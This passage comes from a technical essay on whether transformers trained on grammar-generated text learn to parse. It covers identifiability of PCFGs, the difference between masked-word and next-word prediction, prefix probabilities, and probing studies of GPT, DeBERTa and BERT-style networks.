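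In "a b", the preterminal over the first word is certainly Pa under the first grammar, and is equally likely to be either of the two preterminals under the second. Both grammars have linearly independent emission vectors, but independence determines the preterminal posterior only if those vectors are already known.

In *Identifiability and Unmixing of Latent Parse Trees*, Hsu, Kakade and Liang (2012) studied whether unlimited text determines the rule probabilities of a grammar. In their model, all sentences have the same length and the tree's shape is chosen uniformly at random from all binary shapes. They call a model identifiable if, apart from exceptional cases, only finitely many settings of its parameters fit the text. They allow more than one setting because renaming the nonterminal symbols doesn't change the sentences.

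To test whether a model is identifiable, Hsu and colleagues chose random rule probabilities and calculated how each sentence probability responds to a small change in each parameter. If some combination of small changes has no effect on any sentence probability, infinitely many parameter settings fit the same distribution. They tried vocabularies of two to eight words, with at least two nonterminal symbols and no more symbols than words. General PCFGs were not identifiable for sentences of three, four or five words, even from the full distribution of sentences. Hsu and colleagues believe the same is true at every length.

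With two symbols and two words, the model has nine free parameters. Three-word sentences have only seven free probabilities, so some ambiguity is inevitable. Four-word sentences have 15, but the parameters are still unidentifiable, which a parameter count alone would not have revealed.

The two-word example suggests why. One can replace the symbols of a grammar with slight mixtures of them and rewrite all the rules to match. This is a change of basis, but one that yields valid probabilities if all the old ones were positive and the mixing is slight enough. The argument doesn't depend on sentence length, so it confirms what Hsu and colleagues believed about their model. The mixing also leaves the probability of each tree shape unchanged for every sentence, so this kind of ambiguity affects the marginals of labelled spans, such as Pa over word 1, but not the probability that a group of words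 forms a phrase of some kind. The θ family changes that probability too, but this can't happen in the model of Hsu and colleagues because it fixes the probabilities of the tree shapes in advance.

### Restricted families of grammars

Those who think optimal prediction leads to parsing can reply that these examples allow too many grammars. If the grammar is known in advance to belong to a restricted family, the sentences may be enough to recover its structure, and the span marginals then follow.

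Liu and colleagues show this for hidden Markov models, in which each hidden state produces one word and then leads to the next state. Written as a grammar, such a model produces only right-branching trees. They assume that every word can occur, that the hidden states are equally common, and that the emission vectors are linearly independent, as are the vectors of transition probabilities.

Predicting one word from one other word does not determine the model, even when the predictions cover neighbouring words and words two places apart, in both directions. In one counterexample, a small rotation of the three hidden states changes the emission and transition probabilities but leaves all of these predictions unchanged. Predicting two words jointly from a third does determine the model, up to renaming the states. These predictions form a three-way table, which by Kruskal's 1977 theorem breaks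 down into its components in only one way.

Predicting a single masked word is also sufficient if every three-word string is possible, because Brook's method then recovers the joint distribution of the three words. However, Liu and colleagues assume a hidden Markov model. The same chain read backwards corresponds to a left-branching grammar for the same text, so their result recovers the states but gives no reason to prefer right-branching trees.

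Hsu and colleagues obtained positive results with varying tree shapes by restricting the rules. In one model, a symbol chooses its left and right children independently. In another, the two choices also follow the same probabilities. When there are at least as many words as symbols, both models are identifiable from word-pair statistics if sentences have at least four words, and from word-triple statistics if sentences have at least three words. Mixing the symbols no longer works, because a mixture of independent choices is usually not itself an independent choice. The three-word grammar falls outside these models because Ra's children are not chosen independently. Its left child is Pa with probability 0.80 and its right child is Pa with probability 0.68, so under independence both would be Pa with probability 0.544, but the actual probability is 0.64.

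Their method for recovering the rules also shows why knowing the proportions of the tree shapes matters. In a three-word sentence, the statistics of each pair of words average the contributions of two equally likely shapes:

$$\mu_{12}=\tfrac12(\Psi_1+\Psi_2),\qquad \mu_{13}=\tfrac12(\Psi_2+\Psi_3),\qquad \mu_{23}=\tfrac12(\Psi_1+\Psi_3)$$

Here μ₁₂ is a table of statistics for words 1 and 2, weighted by the third word, and each Ψ is the contribution from a single shape. Adding the first two tables and subtracting the third isolates Ψ₂. Matrix methods then recover the rules from two such tables, computed with different weights. Adding and subtracting tables would not separate the contributions if the proportions were θ and 1 − θ, with θ unknown.

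### Learning the rules from local statistics

*Deep networks learn to parse uniform-depth context-free languages from local statistics* (Parley, Cagnetta and Wyart) studies a harder case, in which the tree's shape varies and the learner isn't told where the phrases are. Its grammars have a fixed number of levels, with v symbols on each level. Each symbol has m₂ rules with two children and m₃ rules with three, chosen at random. No two symbols share an expansion, and all rules with the same number of children are equally likely.

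A group of words can still be ambiguous. The sequence "a b c" may come from a single rule with three children, or "a b" may be one phrase and "c" the start of another.

The learner receives sentences together with the symbols at their roots, and must predict the root symbol of new sentences. Parley, Cagnetta and Wyart propose an algorithm that recovers the rules from the bottom level up:

1. For each pair of adjacent words, measure how its presence correlates with each root symbol. Pairs that are never siblings have much weaker correlations, so the algorithm discards them.
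2. Group the remaining pairs by their pattern of correlations. Two pairs with the same parent have the same pattern, because they influence the root only through that parent. Each group therefore gives the two-child rules of one symbol.
3. Do the same for triples of words, after subtracting the correlations that come from pairs inside them.
4. Use these rules to mark every place where a symbol of the next level could stand, and repeat the procedure with those symbols.

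With exact correlations and a sufficiently large vocabulary, the pair and triple steps provably recover the correct rules for nearly all random grammars, up to renaming the symbols. Some of the marked symbols are spurious, but their effect becomes negligible as the vocabulary grows. Given the rules and their probabilities, the inside and outside recursions can then compute every span marginal.

They also estimate how many sentences the algorithm needs to measure the correlations accurately. For L levels and a probability p₂ of choosing a two-child rule, the number scales as

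$$P^*\sim\left(\frac{p_2^2}{2}\right)^{1-L} v\,m_3\,m_2^{\,L-1}$$

They conjecture that deep networks need about the same number, and the experiments support the predicted scaling. With few rules per symbol, the formula implies that doubling the vocabulary quadruples the amount of data needed. Convolutional networks and transformers both followed this pattern on grammars with two and three levels of rules. With three levels and a quarter of all possible pairs in use, doubling the vocabulary should multiply the data needed by 32, and convolutional networks matched that prediction too. On highly ambiguous grammars with two levels, the convolutional networks' loss also approached the Bayes-optimal value.

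All words in these grammars are at the same depth, which rules out the θ family. In a right-branching tree over three words, the first word is one level closer to the root than the other two, so neither the three-word grammar nor its twin qualifies. The result therefore depends on assumptions about the grammar that don't come from the sentences, and also on the root symbols, which a masked-word predictor never receives. Parley, Cagnetta and Wyart expect correlations between distant words to play a similar role in next-word prediction, but they have not worked out that case or the case of recursive rules. Their proofs cover their algorithm, not networks trained by gradient descent.

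According to Parley, Cagnetta and Wyart, earlier work on trees of fixed shape shows that a learner must reconstruct the hidden tree to learn from a polynomial number of examples. If the same is true when shapes vary, the need to learn from limited data would favour parsing, even though a low loss by itself does not.

### Determined quantities that a network need not encode

Recovering a span marginal from the optimal predictor can require combining its predictions for many different sentences. A network reading one sentence doesn't have to make those other predictions or combine them. So its states for that sentence need not contain the marginal, even if the whole input-output function determines it.

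Suppose we know that the text comes from the original three-word grammar. Then the marginals of Ra and Rb over the last two words are settled, since the symbol is certainly Ra in "a ? b" and Rb in "b ? a". The additive shortcut's sum over the visible words is zero in both cases, so it correctly gives each word probability 1/2. If a network's last layer held only this sum, the network would predict the middle word perfectly, but no probe of that layer could determine whether Ra or Rb covered the last two words.

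## Masked tokens and next tokens require different quantities

Zhao and colleagues proved that the inside-outside algorithm predicts masked words optimally. They left open the case of autoregressive networks such as GPT, which predict each word from the words before it. An optimal next-word predictor has to account for every possible continuation of the sentence, of any length.

The prefix probability π(w₁…wₖ) is the total probability of all sentences that begin with the words w₁ to wₖ. The true probability of the next word is a ratio of two prefix probabilities:

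$$P(w\mid w_1\ldots w_k)=\frac{\pi(w_1\ldots w_k\,w)}{\pi(w_1\ldots w_k)}$$

The sentence ends after word k with probability Z/π(w₁…wₖ), where Z is the probability of w₁…wₖ as a complete sentence. As with masked words, only the true distribution minimises the cross-entropy loss.

Multiplying a sentence's next-word probabilities, including the one for its end, gives the probability of the whole sentence. An optimal next-word predictor therefore determines the probability of every sentence, which optimal predictions of single masked words don't always do, as the bracket language showed. Next-word predictions still don't determine the trees, because string-equivalent grammars, such as the three-word grammar and its left-branching twin, also have the same prefix probabilities.

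### Computing prefix probabilities

A grammar may generate infinitely many sentences with the same beginning, so one can't list them all and add up their probabilities. Jelinek and Lafferty published an efficient method for computing this sum in 1991, and in 1995 Stolcke built the calculation into a left-to-right parser.

Partway through a sentence, some phrases are complete and others are unfinished. After "the dog saw the", the first noun phrase is complete, while the verb phrase and the second noun phrase are not. Inside probabilities account for the complete phrases. For the unfinished ones, let φ(A,j) be the total weight of all partial trees that generate the words before position j and have an A starting at j. Later words don't affect this weight, because the probabilities of all possible continuations add up to 1 if the grammar's trees are always finite.

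A phrase C can start at j as a right child. Its parent A then started at some earlier position i, and the left child B covers the words in between:

$$s(C,j)=\sum_{A\to BC}\;\sum_{i=1}^{j-1}P(A\to BC)\,\varphi(A,i)\,\alpha(B,i,j-1)$$

At the first position there is no earlier phrase, so s is 1 for the root and 0 for every other symbol. A phrase can also start at j as the left child of a larger phrase that starts there too. Let L be the matrix whose entry for A and B is the probability that A rewrites to a pair with B on the left. With the values for all symbols written as row vectors,

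$$\varphi_j=s_j+\varphi_jL,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \varphi_j=s_j(I-L)^{-1}$$

The inverse equals I + L + L² + …, where each power adds one more phrase that starts at the same position. If a symbol can be its own left child, the series is infinite, but the inverse gives its sum in closed form. The inverse depends only on the grammar, so a parser can compute it once and reuse it for every sentence.

A small left-recursive grammar shows the calculation:

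- S → S Pb (0.3), or Pa Pb (0.7)
- Pa → a (1)
- Pb → b (1)

The grammar generates "a b", "a b b", "a b b b" and so on. At the first position, φ(S,1) = 1 + 0.3 + 0.09 + … = 1/0.7 ≈ 1.43. This is the expected number of S phrases that start there, so it can exceed 1. After "a b", the weight of Pb at the third position is 0.3 × (1/0.7) × 0.7 = 0.3, where the last factor is the inside probability of S over "a b". The next word is therefore b with probability 0.3, and the sentence ends with probability 0.7.

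Predicting the masked word in "a b ?" is easier than predicting the next word after "a b", because the mask shows that there is a third word, which can only be b. In Chomsky normal form, a sentence of known length has finitely many trees, so inside-outside never has to sum an infinite series.

In terms of φ, the optimal prediction for position k + 1 is

$$P(w\mid w_1\ldots w_k)=\sum_A P(A\to w)\,\frac{\varphi(A,k+1)}{\pi(w_1\ldots w_k)}$$

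with the sum running over preterminals. The formula for a masked word looks much the same, with the outside probability β in place of φ. But β depends on the words on both sides of the gap, and φ depends only on those to the left.

The inside probabilities of completed spans and φ therefore stay the same as further words arrive, while outside probabilities and span marginals change. In "the old man the boats", the first three words look like a noun phrase until "the boats" shows that "man" is the verb. At "man", an optimal next-word predictor has to give some weight to both analyses. It never has to compute the probability that "the old man" is a noun phrase given the whole sentence. A GPT-style network also couldn't revise its states at "man", because each position receives information only from itself and earlier positions.

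### One grammar, two tasks

In the three-word grammar, each word after the first repeats the previous one with probability 0.8. The first word determines whether Ra or Rb generates the other two, but once the second word is known, both symbols give the same probabilities for the third.

An optimal next-word predictor therefore needs only the position and the previous word, so it can discard the first word once it has read the second. An optimal predictor of the masked middle word needs both neighbours. If the first word is a, the middle word is also a with probability 16/17 or 1/2, depending on the third word.

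In other grammars, next-word prediction requires more computation than masked-word prediction. Suppose that each sentence is a logical formula followed by two copies of its value. A next-word predictor must evaluate the formula to predict the first copy. If that copy is the only masked word, a masked-word predictor can read the answer from the second copy.

When all sentences have the same length, next-word prediction is the special case of masked prediction in which all later words are hidden. For example, masked prediction on "a ? ?" gives a probability of 0.8 for a in second place, as does next-word prediction after "a". When lengths vary, the two tasks differ because the number of masks reveals the sentence's length.

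### The last word of a sentence of known length

Parley's task, predicting the last word of a sentence, lies between masked-token and next-token prediction. As in next-token prediction, no words follow the missing one. But the sentence length is known, because Parley pads shorter sentences with zeros on the left so that the missing word is always in the same position. He describes the task as a special case of next-token prediction, but for the optimal predictor it is closer to masked-token prediction, since the predictor doesn't need to consider whether the sentence might already have ended or might continue after the missing word.

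The standard algorithm does more work than this task requires. Every phrase that contains the last word also ends there, so the last word belongs to the rightmost child at every branching of the tree. Parley therefore restricts the outside pass to spans that end at the last position n. For rules with two children, one of the two double sums in the outside recursion disappears:

$$\beta(A,i,n)=\sum_{B\to CA}\;\sum_{k=1}^{i-1}P(B\to CA)\,\alpha(C,k,i-1)\,\beta(B,k,n)$$

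His own version also covers rules with three children. It returns exactly the same distribution for the last word as the full algorithm.

For "a b ?" in the three-word grammar, the pass starts with β = 1 for S. Ra over the last two words gets 0.5. At the gap, Pa gets 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.02 and Pb gets 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.08, which normalize to the correct probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8.

In a 27-word sentence, 27 of the 378 spans end at the last word. With two-child rules, the restricted pass covers 351 combinations of a span, its parent and its sibling, compared with 6,552 for the full outside pass. The inside pass can also skip spans that contain the last word, because the recursion never uses their inside probabilities.

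After this computation, no phrase of two or more words has both an inside and an outside probability in the chart. Phrases that end at the last word have only an outside probability, and all others have only an inside probability. A span marginal requires both, so the algorithm predicts optimally without computing both probabilities needed for the marginal of any phrase of two or more words.

Predicting a single gap anywhere in the sentence likewise requires only the outside probabilities of spans that contain the gap and the inside probabilities of spans that don't. With several gaps, both probabilities are required for a span that contains one gap but not another. The outside probability is used to predict the gap inside the span, and the inside probability is used to predict the other, but neither prediction multiplies the two together.

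### Near-optimal next-word prediction

The most detailed evidence about next-word prediction on artificial grammars comes from Allen-Zhu and Li. Their main grammars have seven levels, from the root down to the words, with three symbols on every level below the root. Each symbol has two to four equally likely rules, and each rule produces two or three symbols on the next level down. In the hardest grammar, half the sentences have at least 247 words.

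They trained networks with the GPT-2 small design, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads, on 4.9 billion words of fresh text. They also varied the attention mechanism. The original design marks each word's absolute position, while the best variant uses the distances between words. Another variant uses attention that is fixed in advance. Each layer has eight heads, which average over the previous 1, 3, 7 and so on up to 255 words, whatever those words are.

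On the hardest grammar, the divergence from the true next-word distribution was 0.00455 for the original design, 0.00043 for the variant with relative distances and 0.00112 for the variant with fixed attention. If these are averages per word, as seems likely from their size, the best network's total over a 247-word sentence is about 0.11. These networks come much closer to the optimum than the causal networks of Jumelet and Zuidema, whose gap was about 0.05 per word, but a three-word vocabulary is far easier to predict than an English one. Allen-Zhu and Li trained each network only once, so small differences between designs may be due to chance.

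### Symbols at the ends of phrases

Allen-Zhu and Li then trained linear probes to read the parse tree from the last layer. For each word, the probe predicted the symbol above it at each level of the tree. A left-to-right network may not yet have enough information early in a phrase to identify it, so the probe could combine states from all positions, with weights that depended only on position. The table gives the probe's accuracy, in per cent, on the second-hardest grammar. DeBERTa is a variant of BERT, trained here to predict masked words, and the last column shows results for a network with random weights.

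| Level | Original GPT | Relative distances | Fixed attention | DeBERTa | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (just above the words) | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 70.8 |
| 5 | 99.2 | 99.3 | 99.4 | 99.5 | 56.4 |
| 4 | 95.6 | 96.7 | 97.0 | 95.5 | 49.4 |
| 3 | 94.6 | 97.2 | 97.2 | 85.6 | 57.0 |
| 2 (just below the root) | 97.3 | 99.0 | 98.9 | 90.5 | 73.1 |

A second probe predicted whether a phrase on a given level ended at a given word. For the original design on the hardest grammar, its accuracy was at least 98.3 per cent on every level. At the top level it was 99.7 per cent, but random weights gave 99.4, because so few words end a phrase of that size that "no" is nearly always right. The lower levels are more informative. For example, accuracy on level 5 was 98.3 per cent, compared with 85.6 for random weights.

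The GPT networks also held a phrase's symbol near the phrase's last word. A probe could read the symbol almost perfectly from the states at that word and its immediate neighbours. That word is the first point where a left-to-right parser could complete the phrase and enter it in a chart.

These results concern only one of the two kinds of quantity that next-word prediction requires. A symbol at the end of a phrase corresponds to a completed span, whereas φ concerns phrases that are still open. Allen-Zhu and Li discuss a second table for generating text, which gives the probability that a given symbol comes next after the words so far, but they probe for symbols and boundaries instead.

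The probes also test for a single correct answer. In these grammars, the full sentence nearly always determines the tree, even though short stretches of it are ambiguous. Allen-Zhu and Li did not use probes where sentences had several possible trees, because most words had no unique correct symbol. A chart would also hold values for phrases that are not in the final tree, and an optimal predictor has to weigh those phrases while they remain possible. A high probe score on the final tree can't distinguish a network that keeps such weights from one that keeps only the most likely analysis.

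### From resemblance to implementation

Attention patterns are the other part of the argument. Attention in the trained networks depended strongly on the distance between words. Some heads attended mostly to nearby words and others to words far back. To see what else mattered, Allen-Zhu and Li subtracted the average attention for each distance. The remaining attention went mainly to words at the ends of phrases. It was especially strong between two words that ended phrases, and strongest when those phrases were adjacent.

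A chart parser makes similar connections because it combines neighbouring phrases into larger ones. Based on this similarity and the probes, Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that GPT networks learn these grammars by "implementing a dynamic programming-like algorithm". Elsewhere they say only that the attention patterns resemble dynamic programming or that the roles of some heads correlate with it.

Their own variant with fixed attention is evidence against the stronger wording. Its heads can't single out the ends of phrases, because they average over the same distances in every sentence. Yet it had a lower divergence than the original design on the two hardest grammars, and probes of its states did at least as well on the second-hardest. Attention between phrase ends is therefore not necessary for nearly optimal prediction on these grammars or for encoding the tree in the model's states.

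This doesn't rule out dynamic programming in either network. Each layer also transforms the state at every position separately, and a network with fixed attention might use these steps to select the relevant parts of its averages. The variant with relative distances had less than half the divergence of the one with fixed attention, so flexible attention helps. But the attention patterns alone don't show what it is used for, because they are averages over many sentences and would look much the same if the network computed full inside probabilities, recorded only which phrases were possible, or kept a few likely analyses. To tell these apart, an experimenter would have to know what the heads carry from one phrase end to the next, and whether changing it alters the prediction as the recursion requires.

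### Why GPT and BERT may differ

DeBERTa had the same number of layers and heads as the GPT networks, but its states encoded the upper levels of the tree less well. On level 3 of the second-hardest grammar, the probe reached 85.6 per cent for DeBERTa and at least 94.6 per cent for every GPT variant. DeBERTa also didn't store the symbols of large phrases at their last words. Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that networks of this type are less capable of learning deep grammars, and the abstract of their 2025 journal version says that such networks "struggle" with deep structural reasoning.

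The difference is limited to the upper levels of the two hardest grammars. On the third-hardest, the probe was at least 99.7 per cent accurate on every level of DeBERTa's trees, as good as or better than for the original GPT. Training on masked words therefore didn't prevent DeBERTa from encoding every level of a slightly easier grammar, whatever limited it on the harder two. *How transformers learn structured data* also found that BERT-type networks trained on masked words can approximate exact inference, though only for trees of fixed shape.

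One explanation is that nearby words may be enough to fill a gap, a point Allen-Zhu and Li make about masked prediction. An optimal masked predictor depends on the upper levels, because the outside recursion passes through every phrase above the gap, but their contribution may be very small. A formula in Parley for the number of possible last words suggests how quickly that contribution can shrink. In his grammar, for sentences in which every rule has three children, each higher level of rules eliminates only about 22 per cent as many candidates as the level below it.

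Next-word prediction depends more on the upper levels than masked prediction does when a large phrase has just ended. The next word begins another phrase, and only the earlier phrases indicate what that phrase might be. A masked predictor can also use the words that follow, which often identify the new phrase. But only two or three words in each sentence begin a phrase just below the root, so ignoring that level would not make next-word prediction much worse on average either.

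Differences in training may also have contributed. Allen-Zhu and Li selected 15 per cent of the words for DeBERTa to predict, whereas GPT predicts every word. If both trained on the same amount of text, DeBERTa made about 0.7 billion predictions and GPT 4.9 billion. Of the selected words, 80 per cent became masks, 10 per cent stayed as they were and 10 per cent became random words. A 250-word sentence therefore had about 30 masks and roughly four random replacements, some of which would have matched the original by chance. DeBERTa had to fill many gaps at once, in text that often broke the grammar's rules.

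The missing symbols at the ends of phrases are weaker evidence than the probe scores. A GPT network can't identify a phrase before its last words, but DeBERTa has access to the whole sentence at every position, so there is no particular reason for it to store the symbol at the end. This objection doesn't apply to the probe that combines all positions, which still recovered less information about the upper levels.

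Allen-Zhu and Li compare only the GPT networks with the true distribution, so DeBERTa's lower probe scores are ambiguous. If its masked predictions were nearly optimal, it made them without encoding the upper levels accurately, which would count against the view that good masked prediction leads to parsing. If they were well short of optimal, the low scores may only mean that it had not fully learned the grammar. The inside-outside algorithm computes the exact probabilities for masked words in these grammars, so comparing DeBERTa's predictions with them could show which explanation is right.

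## What has been found inside networks trained on grammar-generated text

The probes of GPT and DeBERTa tested for the symbols and boundaries of a single correct tree. Zhao and colleagues also probed for span marginals in the masked networks they had trained on text from their English grammar.

They used artificial text because meaning can distort a probe's results. In 2021, Maudslay and Cotterell found that probes of BERT-like networks parse much less accurately when the sentences are grammatical but meaningless. On ordinary text, a probe can apparently connect two words based on how well their meanings fit. In text from a PCFG, words depend on each other only through the grammar's rules, so the network has no such cues to learn.

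### Probing for trees

The first probe recovers the shape of the tree. Each pair of neighbouring words has a smallest phrase that contains both, and this phrase lies some number of levels below the root. The probe predicts how this depth changes from one pair to the next, and a simple procedure rebuilds the tree from the changes. In the three-word grammar, the smallest phrase containing words 1 and 2 is the whole sentence, at depth 0, and the smallest containing words 2 and 3 is Ra or Rb, at depth 1. The depth therefore rises by 1, whereas in the left-branching twin it falls by 1.

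Zhao and colleagues trained a linear probe and a two-layer neural probe with 16 hidden units on 10,000 sentences. For the network with 12 layers and 12 heads, the two-layer probe reached an F1 of 73.71 on new sentences from the grammar, and the linear probe reached 71.34. Inside-outside, given the full grammar, scored 81.61. F1 stayed below 41 when the probes read the embeddings that enter the first layer, which contain only a word's identity and position.

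These probes took as input the state at one word and the state at the end-of-sentence marker. Zhao and colleagues also gave a two-layer probe the initial embeddings of three adjacent words, before any attention, and it scored 62.67. A probe given only three neighbouring words can therefore achieve most of the 12-layer network's score.

Part of the reason is that F1 counts every phrase equally and most phrases are short. In a perfectly balanced tree, half the phrases have two words. Zhao and colleagues cite a 2020 study in which Vilares and colleagues probed BERT on real English and scored each phrase length separately. F1 was over 80 for two-word phrases but below 60 for ten-word phrases. The overall score can be respectable even when the probe recovers long phrases poorly, and long phrases take a chart parser the most steps to build.

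### Probing for span marginals

The second probe predicts the span marginal of each span's most probable symbol. Zhao and colleagues trained a separate probe for each span length and gave it the last-layer states at the span's first and last words.

Zhao and colleagues ran two checks. In the first, they replaced the last-layer states with the initial embeddings, and the correlation between predicted and true values dropped sharply. The second was a control task, which Hewitt and Liang introduced in 2019 to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. For each pair of words, Zhao and colleagues drew a random number between 0 and 1 and used it as the label of every span that starts with the first word and ends with the second. These labels have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can predict them only by memorising word pairs.

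The table shows the correlations for English newspaper sentences. All rows except the last are for the network with 12 layers and 12 heads.

| Span length in words | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer probe, span marginals | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Two-layer probe, control labels | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Advantage | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
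| Linear probe, span marginals | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| Linear probe, control labels | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Advantage | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.02 | −0.07 |
| Two-layer probe, one-layer network | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.68 |

The evidence that the states encode the marginals is good for two-word spans. A correlation of 0.93 accounts for about 86 per cent of the variation, and both probes predict the marginals far better than the control labels. The evidence is weak for ten-word spans. The two-layer probe accounts for about 59 per cent of the variation and predicts span marginals only slightly better than random numbers, while the linear probe does worse.

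The network may contribute more to the 0.77 than the advantage of 0.09 over the control task suggests. The control task measures what the probe can memorise, and memorising word pairs may not help much with real marginals, which depend on the whole sentence. The lower correlation with the initial embeddings suggests that it helps little. But a probe flexible enough to fit random labels at 0.68 is poorly suited to showing whether the network computed a quantity or the probe assembled it from simpler features.

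Although the one-layer network can't build phrases up over several layers, its correlation at ten words is 0.68, which is 0.09 lower than the twelve-layer network's.

Zhao and colleagues also measured how well the probe ranks the spans of a sentence. For ten-word spans, the rank correlation was only 0.43. They attribute this to nearly all ten-word spans having marginals close to zero, which the probe can't put in order. The ordinary correlation depends mainly on the few spans with large marginals. The states therefore seem to indicate which long spans are probable phrases, but not how improbable the others are. An approximate predictor may not need more than that, since spans with tiny marginals hardly affect the prediction.

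Another difficulty is that string-equivalent grammars can assign different marginals to the same text. The probe is trained on these marginals, but the network never receives them. If a network's states distinguish the eight sentences of the three-word grammar, a flexible enough probe could learn any assignment of marginals to those sentences.

The probes of Zhao and colleagues faced a harder test because they had to work on new sentences. Correlations barely fell even when a probe was trained on the network's states for artificial sentences and tested on its states for newspaper sentences. The states must therefore contain features that correlate with the grammar's phrases across many different sentences. The probes' success doesn't show that the network computed those features using the grammar's rules.

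### Layers and attention distances

Tree information appears in earlier layers of trained networks than it would in the constructed transformers. In a trained network, the linear probe for trees usually reached an F1 of at least 60 after one layer and improved little after layer 3 or 4. The exact constructions of Zhao and colleagues need 49 layers for a 25-word sentence, and even the parallel algorithm of Jerad and colleagues could take about 12 steps, each of several layers. The early levelling-off is easier to explain if the probe mostly detects short phrases, or if the network estimates the tree from patterns without building it step by step. Zhao and colleagues say they don't know how to reduce the number of layers in their constructions to that of BERT.

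They also calculated the average attention distance of each head. For every word, they averaged the distances to all the other words, weighted by the attention each received, and then averaged the results over words and sentences. In the first layer, several heads had an average distance below 3. Distances generally grew in later layers, and some heads exceeded 12, about the distance for a head that splits its attention equally between the first and last words of a typical sentence.

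The increase agrees with the general order of the inside pass, from short spans to long ones. But each layer of the constructions handles spans of one length, whereas heads in the same layer of a trained network attended over different distances. A network that collected local clues first and wider context later, without computing any inside probabilities, could produce the same averages. Zhao and colleagues accept that their construction can't explain the mixed distances, and they concede alongside this analysis that the mechanism may be far from inside-outside.

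### Predictions outside the training distribution

*How transformers learn structured data* (Garnier-Brun, Mézard and colleagues) uses a grammar simple enough that a network's outputs can be compared with the exact predictions. Every sentence has 16 symbols, which are the leaves of a four-level binary tree whose shape never changes. The same four symbols occur at every level, and each pair of siblings has only one possible parent. Because the tree's shape is known, belief propagation computes the exact predictions.

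Garnier-Brun and colleagues can also remove the structure in the upper part of the tree. At filtering level k, the symbols k levels below the root are drawn independently given the root, each with the same probabilities as in the full grammar, and everything below that level is generated as usual. At k = 0 the grammar is intact, and at k = 4 the 16 symbols are independent given the root. Each filtering level has its own version of belief propagation, which is exact for text generated at that level.

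The transformers had four layers with one attention head each, and were trained to predict either the root or one masked symbol. An alphabet of four symbols gives 4¹⁶, or about 4.3 billion, possible strings of length 16, and the main experiments used 131,072 or 262,144 training sentences. On new sentences from the training distribution, the networks approached the accuracy of belief propagation, and their probabilities closely matched the exact ones.

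Tests on sentences from a different filtering level than the network's training text were more revealing. The network matched the accuracy of the version of belief propagation that fits its training text. That version is not optimal on these sentences, because it assumes correlations that are absent or leaves out ones that are present.

The three-word grammar shows why such a test is useful. Suppose a network has learned the grammar, and the test text keeps the first word but draws the other two independently given the first. Each still repeats the first word with its old probability, 0.8 for the second and 0.68 for the third. The third word now adds no information about the middle one, so when the first word is "a", the best prediction for the middle word is always "a" with probability 0.8. A network that performs exact inference for the original grammar will still assign "a" a probability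 of 16/17 in "a ? a" and 1/2 in "a ? b". Its loss is 0.640, compared with 0.500 for a predictor that uses only the first word.

Any method that learns successfully should reach low loss on the training distribution, since training rewards it, but training doesn't reward a network for making the same mistakes as belief propagation on filtered text. A network that makes them anyway has probably learned a general rule that combines evidence as belief propagation does, rather than heuristics that happen to work on typical sentences. The networks that learned to predict the root even became worse on heavily filtered text late in training, when they learned the long-range correlations that such text lacks.

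Garnier-Brun and colleagues went furthest, testing the masked network on uniformly random strings. Its probabilities still correlated strongly with the exact ones, but with more scatter, so the match is approximate.

None of these tests can distinguish one exact method from another. In the example above, the additive shortcut also gives 16/17 and 1/2, without using phrases. Narrowing down the method requires looking inside the network.

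### Ancestors, attention maps and a missing downward pass

Garnier-Brun and colleagues probed a masked network trained on the full grammar. They froze the network and trained two-layer probes on 16,384 labelled sentences to predict the symbols above a word in the parse tree from the network's state at that word alone. Probes on the network's nth layer predicted ancestors up to n levels above the word well, and higher ones less well. For example, probes on the second layer reliably predicted the parent and grandparent.

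A word's grandparent depends on a block of four words, so a probe can recover it reliably only if attention has brought information from the whole block to the word's position. The probes for different layers had the same training data, so the differences between layers come from the network. As a further check, Garnier-Brun and colleagues trained probes at only some positions.

The attention maps suggest the same order. In networks trained on the full grammar, the layers form a hierarchy that resembles how belief propagation combines neighbouring blocks as it moves up the tree. Attention also varied with the training text. With k = 3, it concentrated on nearest neighbours, and the blocks grew as k fell. With k = 4, where no larger blocks exist, it was nearly uniform.

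Standard belief propagation sends messages up four levels and back down four, which suggests eight layers, but these networks have only four. Garnier-Brun and colleagues therefore designed a transformer that runs an exact algorithm in four layers with a single head. It needs embeddings of 28 numbers, compared with 128 in the trained networks. Attention at each layer selects the neighbouring block, and the rest of the layer multiplies and adds the probabilities.

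This design uses only an upward pass. As information moves up the tree, each position also stores extra values, on the order of the square of the number of symbols, which are used at the top of the tree to compute the prediction for a masked word. This resembles the version of inside-outside that carries derivatives upwards. If the trained networks work like this, they compute the exact predictions without the up-and-down procedure, and many of the usual downward messages need not appear in their states.

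Garnier-Brun and colleagues present their design for this algorithm as a proof that four layers are enough, and say that it is not an exact explanation of what the trained networks do. Their probes read the true ancestors, whereas belief propagation passes on probabilities for all possible symbols. This difference disappears for a complete sentence from this grammar, because its 16 symbols determine every ancestor with certainty.

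### Loss plateaus that match calculated values

Parley extends this kind of study to trees of varying shape. He trained GPT-style networks to predict the last word of a sentence. During training, their loss on the 27-word test sentences with all-ternary trees fell in steps separated by long plateaus. He calculated the loss expected at each plateau if the network had learned only part of the grammar.

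The first plateau comes from the last three words. With Parley's settings, two of the eight possible last words, on average, complete a grammatical triple with the two words before them. Two on average also form a grammatical pair with the word immediately before. In text with mixed tree shapes both endings are common, and these three words alone don't show which one is correct. If the two sets of candidates never overlapped, there would be four equally likely words and a loss of ln 4, or 1.39. Allowing for overlap gives

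$$\mathcal L\simeq\ln(vf)+(1-f)\ln 2$$

where v = 8 is the number of words and f = 1/4 is the fraction of all possible pairs and triples that the grammar allows. The result is 1.21, and the networks' first plateau agrees well with it. Networks that saw only all-ternary sentences don't have to choose between pairs and triples. Their first plateau should be at ln 2, or 0.69.

Networks trained on mixed shapes reach this second level when they learn to recognise the three words before the final triple as a phrase. If those words form a complete triple, the last three words almost certainly do too.

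Further steps correspond to higher levels of the grammar. If N parent symbols are still possible above the last word, and each has m₃ ternary rules, then together they allow m₃N triples out of v³. The true last word always fits, and each of the others fits with a probability that depends on this fraction:

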